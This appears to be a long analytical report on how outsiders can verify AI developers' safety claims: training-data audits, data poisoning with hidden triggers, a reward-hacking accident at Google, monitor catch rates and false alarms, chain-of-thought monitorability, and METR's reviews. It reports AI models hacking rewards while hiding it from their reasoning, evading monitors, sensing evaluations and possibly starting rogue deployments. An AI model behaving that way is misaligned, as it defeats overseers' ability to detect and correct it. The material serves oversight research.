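Without the commitment, a cheating developer could start from convenient weights, or choose the data and its order so that an innocent-looking dataset produced the model it already had. So the developer has to plan for verification before the training run begins.

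When the verifier repeats segment i, it starts from checkpoint W_{i−1} and obtains new weights Ŵ_i. It then compares them with the checkpoint that the developer reported, W_i:

error = 2‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / (‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖)

The double bars stand for distance, so this is the gap between the two results as a share of how far the weights moved. Even an honest run won't give exactly zero, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently each time, so the verifier has to tolerate some error. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed this noise by recording rounding decisions during training, which makes cheating harder to hide. They exactly reproduced the training of GPT-2, a very small model by present standards, on different types of GPU.

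The tests that need little compute use a form of membership inference, which is much easier here because the verifier has the checkpoints from before and after each training segment. Choi and colleagues found that a model memorises data most strongly just after training on it, so the verifier can check whether the model's predictions on the documents listed for a segment suddenly improved between the two checkpoints. If they didn't, the developer probably trained on something else.

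This test also puts an upper limit on how much data the developer could have swapped. The verifier first measures how much predictions improved on text the model definitely wasn't trained on, and finds the level that the lowest 10% fall below. If only 1% of the listed documents fall below that level, at most about 10% of them can be fakes, because documents the model had never processed would fall below it 10% of the time.

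Choi and colleagues estimate that verification can take as little as 1.3% of the computing power used for training, but they acknowledge that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few documents.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 20 of them, using 2% of the original computing power. If the developer misreported the data in 200 segments, the verifier has about a 99% chance of repeating at least one of those. If the developer hid hazardous papers in only five segments, the chance is about 10%. Even if the verifier picks one of the five, the papers may have changed the weights too little to exceed the tolerance. The method is therefore good at checking proportions and catching widespread misreporting, but rather poor at checking the absence claim in Claim C.

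### Whether hardware or mathematics could replace disclosure

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may hold the weights and the data and can keep them secret. Outsiders normally get neither, so they would need someone else to run the tests or a way to run them without seeing the weights or the data.

A secure enclave could probably run the memorisation test now. The test only requires running each checkpoint on a sample of documents, and the GLM-5.1 trial suggests this is practical even for a very large model. The developer would load the checkpoints and documents, and the outsider would receive the scores and the fingerprints of the files.

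Repeating a segment of training is much harder. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, enough to fill 200 H100 GPUs before they process any text. If the developer trained for 90 days on 50,000 GPUs and saved 1,000 checkpoints, each segment would have taken about two hours. Repeating one on 200 GPUs would take about three weeks, and longer in protected mode. In practice, the verifier would need to borrow a large part of the developer's cluster.

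The developer could also do the original training inside enclaves, which would produce attestations during training. The attestations would identify the training code as well as the data files, so they could also support claims about training methods. The developer would have to protect every machine in the cluster, but existing enclave evaluations have used one machine at a time.

A zero-knowledge proof of training would show that a committed dataset and training program produced a committed set of weights, without revealing the dataset, program or weights. It would need no special hardware. In 2023, Choi and colleagues dismissed cryptographic methods as too slow. The following year, Abbaszadeh and colleagues published a faster system called Kaizen, which took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 small images for a model with 10 million parameters. Anyone could check the proof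 in a fraction of a second.

The OLMo 2 stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated had 23,852 steps. At Kaizen's rate of 15 minutes per step, zero-knowledge proofs for that stage would take more than eight months, even if its steps were as small as Kaizen's. Each step actually processed about 2 million tokens through a model 100 times larger than Kaizen's. A method a thousand times faster would still be too slow for that stage, which is a minor part of training a small model, so zero-knowledge proofs can't replace disclosure at present model sizes.

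Enclaves and proofs can show which files the developer used, but someone still has to establish what those files contain.

### What complete access to the data would show

Even if the developer gave outsiders every document it used and proved that none were missing, reading a random sample could not confirm that the data contained nothing hazardous, for the same reason that clean answers from an API cannot confirm an absence. If 3,000 randomly chosen documents out of 10 billion were harmless, up to about 10 million of the rest could still be hazardous.

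They would have to search instead, and EleutherAI's demonstration showed that searches miss things. An outsider could estimate how much a search misses by planting known test documents in a copy of the data and counting how many the search finds. With that precaution, complete access could give good evidence for the first half of Claim C.

Inspecting a model's training data would tell outsiders much less about how the model behaves than about what the data contains. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other researchers have since caused similar changes with data that was harmless or unrelated in meaning to the behaviour. An inspector looking for dangerous content would have found nothing wrong with some of these datasets.

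Screening is even less reliable if someone is trying to defeat it. In a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role play. An attacker outside the company may not get that much practice, but a developer's own staff or models could.

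Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a problem that affects even inspectors who test data by training a model on it. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the lists, so the data contained no German. Another copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never in response to the control prompts.

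They found the same pattern with other traits in the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B:

| Trait | Trigger | Planted data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | An instruction used with the planted data | 6.7% | 15.7% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the planted data, the task (writing lists) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, so the model can learn to associate the trait with either one. They argue that it tends to associate the trait with the task, so the trait stays hidden when the model does anything else. The clean data contains the task without the trait, which makes the name the better predictor of the trait.

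If this also happens in larger models, a developer can't establish that a dataset is safe by inspecting or testing it in isolation, because the rest of the training data can change its effect. An auditor would have to test the model trained on the full mixture, using tests that include the trigger, without knowing what the trigger is. The evidence so far comes from fine-tuning small models, and the effect isn't universal. With enough planted data, a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer in German from that data alone.

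Access to the training data therefore helps outside researchers check Claim A but does little to help them check Claim B, because a model trained on data that looks harmless may still behave badly.

### Google's training accident

The second half of Claim C concerns how the developer rewarded the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) warned that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. An accident at Google later showed how such a decision can go wrong.

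Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading to get a high score instead of doing the task properly. Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

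If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

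Google deserves credit for publishing this. A developer that had the same accident in a production run might not notice it, and would have more to lose by disclosing it.

### Whether an API would have been enough

An outsider with only the public API would have had little chance of discovering the accident. They could have set programming tasks with a tempting shortcut and counted how often the model took it, but detecting hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention also requires seeing that reasoning. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that Google had replaced Gemini's detailed reasoning with summaries. With only a summary, an outsider couldn't tell whether the model or the summariser had left out a plan to cheat.

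An outsider could easily have measured the change with extended API access to unsummarised reasoning from both the final model and a version saved early in training. By a standard calculation, about 45 hacks from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 11.2% to 36.4% in the share that went unmentioned. With only the final version, the outsider would have found that about a third of hacks went unmentioned but would not have known whether that was unusual.

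Even with both versions, the outsider could not have told why one mentioned fewer of its hacks. Training might have penalised the model for mentioning them, or the model might have learned to solve the tasks with less writing. Google could distinguish these explanations because it had the comparison run and the training records. Queries can give an outsider good reason to doubt the second half of Claim C, but they cannot confirm it, because a model that openly discusses its hacks could still have been under some pressure that had little effect.

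To check the procedure, outsiders need the code that computed the rewards. They could then run a fairly simple test without the weights by taking recorded answers from training, replacing the reasoning before each one with neutral text, and computing the rewards again. If a reward changed, the reasoning had influenced it. Outsiders could also submit the test as code for the developer to run, and the developer could return only the two sets of rewards. This test would probably have caught Google's mistake.

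Inspecting the reward code would not catch everything. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so penalizing suspicious-looking answers might also teach the model to write less suspicious reasoning, even if the reward code never processed the reasoning. A large run can also use many grading programs, and the developer would have to supply the version of each one that it used.

Interviews with staff can mislead, because even an honest engineer can be wrong about what the reward code processed. Anthropic, for example, has corrected a statement about training pressure on its models' chain of thought. Records made during training are more reliable than memories, especially if the developer publishes cryptographic fingerprints of its reward code and logs while training is under way.

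Someone also has to ask for those records before the run starts. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) cites *We need third-party training-run assessments to ensure AI safety*, a July 2026 article by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. An assessor present during training could compare the logs with the jobs running on the cluster and notice a run the developer had left out. An outsider who arrives after training can check only the runs the developer lists.

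## Claims that monitoring works

Claim D of the invented safety case is that the monitor catches at least 95% of sabotage attempts by the developer's programming agent. For monitoring to work, the monitor also has to receive a record of what the agent did, false alarms have to be rare enough for staff to check them, and someone has to act on the real alarms.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), written for Apollo Research, divides the claim that monitoring works into six narrower claims. The first three are that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent that went rogue, and that they are trustworthy. The third matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share the agent's flaws.

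For Claim D, five quantities are worth separating.

| Quantity | What an API user can observe | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on known kinds of misconduct | Nothing for internal agents; for public filters, how often they block known hazardous requests | Run an outsider's labelled transcripts through the monitor |
| Catch rate on unknown kinds | Nothing for internal agents; for public filters, how they handle requests the tester invents | The same, with kinds of misconduct the developer has not tested |
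| Share of activity monitored | Nothing | Compare the monitor's records with an independent list of jobs |
| False-alarm rate | How often public filters block harmless requests | Sample logs of ordinary work |
| Response to alarms | Almost nothing | Insert test cases unannounced |

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about filters on public services. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time they needed to find a general method for doing so rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Those results do not apply to the programming agent in Claim D, because customers cannot give it tasks or see what its monitor flags.

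GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines systems that review an agent's actions after it has taken them. It identifies only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about such monitoring, and concludes that the published information was not enough for outsiders to assess the overall effectiveness of either system.

### What sixty caught attempts show

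Suppose the developer plants 60 sabotage attempts and the monitor flags them all. The same rule that bounds a model's failure rate after a run of clean answers gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/60, or 5%, so the catch rate is at least about 95%. If the monitor had missed one attempt, the developer would have needed 93 attempts to support the same claim. With 200 attempts, the monitor could miss at most four, and in the earlier example it missed eight.

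Since the result covers only sabotage attempts like the ones planted, an outsider could also test the monitor on kinds of attempts the developer never used to build or tune it. If the monitor caught 14 of 20 such attempts, its catch rate for them would be between about 48% and 85%. This test would still cover only kinds of sabotage that a person had thought of.

UK AISI reports results from its own monitor with suitable caution. The institute built it to find models cheating in evaluations, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated its miss rate on examples of cheating that people had identified. It then treated the number of cases the monitor found as a minimum.

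A developer can also compare the monitor's flags with reports from a separate source. OpenAI has said that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI reasonably objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misconduct. The number of reports also matters. If employees had flagged 20 transcripts, a monitor that caught all of them would support a catch rate of only about 86%, even if those cases were typical.

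### From a flag to a response

A flagged transcript may never reach a person because, as GovAI points out, later filters can discard what an earlier one flagged. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. Anthropic had published how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach human review.

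For an invented system, suppose that 80% of agent activity is monitored, the monitor flags 95% of sabotage within that activity, later filters keep 90% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 90% of the cases they receive. The share of all sabotage that leads to action is

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 62%

This assumes sabotage is equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity. If it is more common where no monitor is running, the true share will be lower.

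Monitoring coverage is a concern. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a 2026 exercise in which outside testers with deep access found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including activity that no monitor covered.

GovAI wants companies to report the share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of planted attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks for the delay between an attack and its detection. The delay matters because an alarm the next morning may help investigators but won't stop an attack that an agent finishes in ten minutes.

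### A thousand false alarms

Real sabotage is probably rare, which makes even a low false-alarm rate expensive. Suppose there are ten real cases in a million sessions, the monitor catches 95% of them, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent sessions:

True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours. If staff had time to review only a random tenth, they would expect to find about one real case. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. An outsider would need about 300,000 innocent sessions without a false alarm to confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence.

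Summary scores can hide this problem. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score called g-mean² to measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. OpenAI has released code for it. The score is the catch rate multiplied by the share of innocent cases left unflagged, so the monitor above scores 0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.95. A monitor with the same catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would still score 0.90, yet it would raise about 50,000 false alarms in a million sessions. The score is useful for comparing models in an experiment, but a safety case also needs the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how many alarms staff can review.

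### Running an outsider's transcripts through the monitor

The simplest way for an outsider to test the monitor is to write a set of transcripts, some with sabotage and some without, and have the developer run the monitor on them. The outsider keeps the labels hidden from the developer and, as with a probe, should ask for scores as well as verdicts. The scores also show how many false alarms the developer would have to accept to catch more sabotage.

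The transcripts have to resemble the agent's own work. If the monitor reads reasoning, transcripts written by a person or another model may be much easier or harder to judge than ones from the developer's agent. The best transcripts would come from asking that agent to carry out harmless sabotage exercises under the outsider's direction. Text transcripts are also a problem for testing activation probes, because they contain no activations. The developer can generate activations by running the agent on the text, but these may differ from the activations of an agent that chose the same actions itself.

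A developer could cheat by using a stricter monitor for the test than for daily work, or by lowering the alarm threshold and ignoring the extra alarms. An attestation of the test would not show whether the same monitor runs on the developer's own traffic. The transcripts, like submitted code, also reveal the test to the developer, so the outsider needs new transcripts for the next test.

### Sampling logs under supervision

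Outsiders could check a monitor's coverage well by reading real logs on the developer's premises, without taking copies. They would pick 300 jobs at random from billing records or from the system that assigns work to GPUs, then look for each one in the monitor's records. If all 300 are there, coverage of the listed jobs is above about 99%, with 95% confidence. The list must come from somewhere other than the monitoring system, because any job that system missed would be absent from its records.

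Sampling can also give a rough false-alarm rate, but it is a poor way to find sabotage that the monitor missed. If ten sessions in a million contain sabotage, a random sample of 3,000 will most likely contain none. The outsider could improve the odds by reading sessions that scored just below the alarm threshold, or those where the agent could access especially sensitive systems. That would find some sabotage that the monitor almost flagged, but not sabotage that it scored as entirely innocent.

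The developer could leave jobs off the list or edit the logs before the visit. Comparing the total number of tokens in the logs with the computing power used might expose a large omission, but a few missing sessions would be indistinguishable from normal variation. The developer may also have good reasons to redact customer data or trade secrets, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a redaction hides something else.

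### Inserting test cases unannounced

An outside researcher can test the whole monitoring process, including the human reviewers, with a transcript of simulated sabotage. The researcher prepares the transcript, and a few staff place it among the day's real logs without telling the reviewers. The researcher then records whether the monitor flags it, whether a reviewer escalates it, and how long each step takes. The test does no harm, because the agent in the transcript never acted on a real system.

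When an outside researcher uses test cases to check monitoring, someone at the company has to know about the test and could warn the reviewers. The developer could also route the test cases through a better-staffed queue, or insert them only in parts of the company that are well monitored. The researcher can reduce these risks by choosing the times and places at random and telling insiders as late as possible.

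Inserting too many tests can also change how reviewers respond. If an outsider adds 60 test cases to a million sessions that contain ten real ones, most of the convincing alarms will be tests, and reviewers may start to assume that any dramatic transcript is a drill. Spreading the 60 cases over a year would make the test more realistic, but the monitor and the agent may both change during that time.

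### An auditor in a box

Outsiders often need to check logs that a developer will not show them. Under a 2026 proposal for an "auditor in a box", an open-weight language model would read the logs inside a secure enclave. The developer and the outsider would first sign a plan listing the inputs, prompts, code and outputs. The model would then answer the agreed questions, and a simple program would release only the agreed findings, possibly a single yes or no each week.

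For Claim D, the model could look for sessions that resemble sabotage but did not trigger an alarm, though the plan would need to allow for the model's own mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million sessions, it would report about 1,000 missed cases even if the monitor had missed none, so asking whether the monitor missed anything would always produce a yes. The two sides could instead agree on a limit for the number of reported misses, set well above 1,000. But chance alone would move the count by about 30 either way, so ten real misses would not be detectable. The count could show that the monitor had failed across a whole type of work, but it would be much less useful for finding a few serious incidents.

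Under the proposal, a developer that thinks the model has flagged it wrongly can appeal by submitting further evidence, which the model evaluates inside the enclave under rules both sides have signed. A public ledger records both failed and successful appeals, which would expose a developer that kept rewording its evidence until the model accepted it. A working prototype runs example plans in a real enclave, though its designers were still looking for people to use it on problems they cared about.

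The enclave cannot detect whether the developer withheld or altered logs before submitting them. The proposal therefore relies on an auditor with access to the developer's systems, who returns periodically to check that the logs still come from live operations. Both sides can also download the open model, so a dishonest developer could test wording on its own copy to find some that the model misjudges. A closed model would be harder to test this way, but the developer would have less reason to trust it with confidential logs.

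Gloria Z suggests enforcing safeguards in the software that runs the model, so that every request has to pass through its filters and audit logging. If that software ran in an enclave, an outsider could be fairly confident that that machine's logs were complete, but the developer could still run the agent on a machine outside the scheme.

### Monitoring depends on readable reasoning

Every catch rate in a safety case depends on the agent continuing to leave the kind of evidence the monitor uses. Much of that evidence is in the agent's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported in December 2025 that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), access to GPT-5's reasoning raised catch rates on hidden side tasks by more than 50 percentage points.

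The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, but the monitors also caught Sonnet 4.5 very often without any reasoning. An outsider who receives only summaries may therefore be unable to tell how much a monitor depends on the full reasoning.

By late 2026, this evidence was becoming less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind it, add that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the findings:

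- Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- In simulated tests, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did.
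- In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

The second finding comes from tests with explicit instructions, and UK AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves.

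OpenAI researchers reached a similar conclusion. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models could do more without written reasoning after some changes to the architecture, and when they predicted text better after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could improve models' control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This is a problem for OpenAI, which describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of its safety cases.

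Sources disagree to some extent about what could replace chain-of-thought monitoring. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that it had "no good substitute now", as The Stack reported. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* likewise argued that OpenAI had no promising backup plan and used no other methods that look inside the model. But OpenAI's October account lists activation probes as its first layer of monitoring. Because probes can fail on unfamiliar kinds of deception, they seem better suited to supplementing chain-of-thought monitoring than to replacing it.

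### What outsiders can measure and what they must be told

Outsiders can measure some of this through an API. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes how researchers ran the model on their own tasks without written reasoning. They estimated that the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long people take, is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because few of their tasks were too hard for the model. Based on data up to April 2026, they had expected models not to pass 7 minutes until 2028. Anyone repeating this has to trust that the API switches the reasoning off rather than hiding it, although a suspiciously slow answer would suggest hidden reasoning.

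Deliberate concealment is harder to measure. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* says that current models seem to have little reason to conceal anything, and that even with a reason they may do it badly or admit to it. The paper therefore tests whether models can follow instructions about what to include in or leave out of their reasoning while solving real tasks. An outsider with access to the unsummarised reasoning can run the same test. The test measures what a model can do when asked, so the result is better evidence of a possible weakness in Claim D than of actual misconduct.

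Outsiders need the developer to tell them whether the monitor reads the full reasoning, a summary or only the actions, and whether training rewarded or penalised the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is an outside assessment of OpenAI's disclosure that grading models in some of its recent training runs had access to the chain of thought. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI that the evidence did not show damage to monitorability, but it was possible only because OpenAI had found the mistake and shared its analysis.

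An outsider also needs the catch rate with and without the reasoning. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of attempts when the agent's reasoning is readable and 45% when it is not, a gap similar to the one METR found with GPT-5. If a new version of the agent leaves no useful reasoning in 30% of its attempts, the overall catch rate becomes

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 45% = 80%

The monitor would not have changed. A stronger agent may also reduce the 45%. METR found that when monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, its chance of success seemed to depend on how capable it was compared with the monitor. A developer that upgrades the agent therefore has to remeasure both catch rates before repeating Claim D.

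## What reviewers working with the developers have been able to confirm

Some facts about a model, such as whether a training run ever penalised its written reasoning, would not show up in any test. Reviewers have to read internal documents and question staff to learn them. METR has done much of this work so far, first by reviewing Anthropic's written safety arguments and later by sending its own staff into the company. It has caught errors and prompted corrections, but it has had to rely on what the company told it for many of the underlying facts.

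### METR's list of assumptions

In summer 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked that argument over about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, a review by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below a company threshold for dangerous autonomy.

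METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. The assumptions included these:

- No training had silently reduced a dangerous capability.
- The model did not do enough hidden computation between one visible token and the next to reason about something like sandbagging.
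- Training had never directly rewarded the chain of thought for pleasing people, or penalised it for mentioning misbehaviour.
- Anthropic had not seen any version of the model play dumb in tests, and had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- METR's access was good enough to draw out roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally.

METR confirms that Anthropic completed a checklist of assumptions, which are largely things that an outsider cannot learn through an API. METR cannot publish the answers, so readers don't know which assumptions the company confirmed. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.

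To check Anthropic's written answers, METR asked the company to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew of an error could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not read them. Anthropic used its internal messaging system to invite volunteers, and METR could arrange private interviews with them and with other staff. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers.

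One consistent interview is weak evidence. Suppose that one of the answers was false and that 20% of the relevant staff knew it. A single interview with a randomly chosen, candid employee would have a 20% chance of exposing the error. Fifteen interviews, about as many as METR held for a later assessment, would have a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%

Volunteers are not a random sample, however, and people who know something awkward may be less likely to come forward.

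### An answer that changed

A follow-up question from METR was more productive than the interview. Anthropic had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later explained publicly, in documentation for another model, how it had dealt with such pressure.

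The correction affected one of the report's main claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model could learn to leave bad aims out of its reasoning without planning to hide them, especially if training had encouraged this. It still considered this unlikely to create much risk in a model with Opus 4's limited abilities.

Finding this required going back through the training history, which Anthropic's own staff did. Holding the weights would not have helped METR find it. If Anthropic had repeated its first answer, METR would probably have had no way to tell that the answer was wrong.

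METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, which adjust the computing power used in training for improvements in methods. Anthropic used the estimates to help rule out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Opus 4, and it explained its method and shared some further details. METR also considered running its own transcripts of misbehavior through Anthropic's monitors, but after talking to the company's researchers, it concluded that the transcripts did not match what the monitors were designed to detect.

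METR's review improved the report. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

### Four developers in one assessment

In February and March 2026, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unsummarised reasoning, and explained how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

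METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. METR based this conclusion on its own tests as well as on what the companies told it, so the conclusion relies less on the companies' word than the 2025 review did.

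The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR rightly calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, besides the four in the report, and withdrew after METR found something alarming.

Companies could also have METR redact or anonymise their confidential information. METR noted redactions only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that it left out some interesting supporting details without saying so.

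### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed this section of the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

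METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied partly on its own tests of the model and on the fact that nobody had publicly reported by then that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Someone told only that an outside reviewer had endorsed the conclusion would not know that the safety argument had failed the review.

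In October, METR reached a similar verdict on another section of Anthropic's reporting, published in August 2026, about misaligned models in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. A Japanese news account, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), summarises the findings. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of 15 July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They did not think Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk if there had been one.

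Anthropic's internal version included examples of worrying behaviour, and of how monitors had responded to it, that the public version omitted. After reading them, the reviewers thought that two ways of sabotaging safety research were more dangerous than the public version suggested, and that the monitoring was weaker. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the omitted items. Reading documents, without access to the model, was therefore enough to change the reviewers' view of the safeguards.

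The biosecurity organisation SecureBio did a comparable review of the chemical and biological section of the February report. 春夏冬 recounts that SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. SecureBio agreed that Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk of catastrophe from known weapons, and that the risk from new weapons was low but substantially uncertain. Such evidence could support Claim A of the invented safety case, although Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review.

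### Most of the evidence redacted

METR's deepest look at a developer so far examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the task for eleven weeks, from August to October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

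METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

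Internal access mattered to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument untenable.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its opening note that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

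METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader therefore has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. In the 2025 review, by contrast, Anthropic's redactions were small. METR publicly assessed their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and whether they affected any of its disagreements. It found the redactions reasonable.

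The same investigation showed how a public summary can differ from the private text. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

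The difference mattered because a factor of two was close to a company warning level, although the public sentence was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

### Trusted reviewers or public evidence

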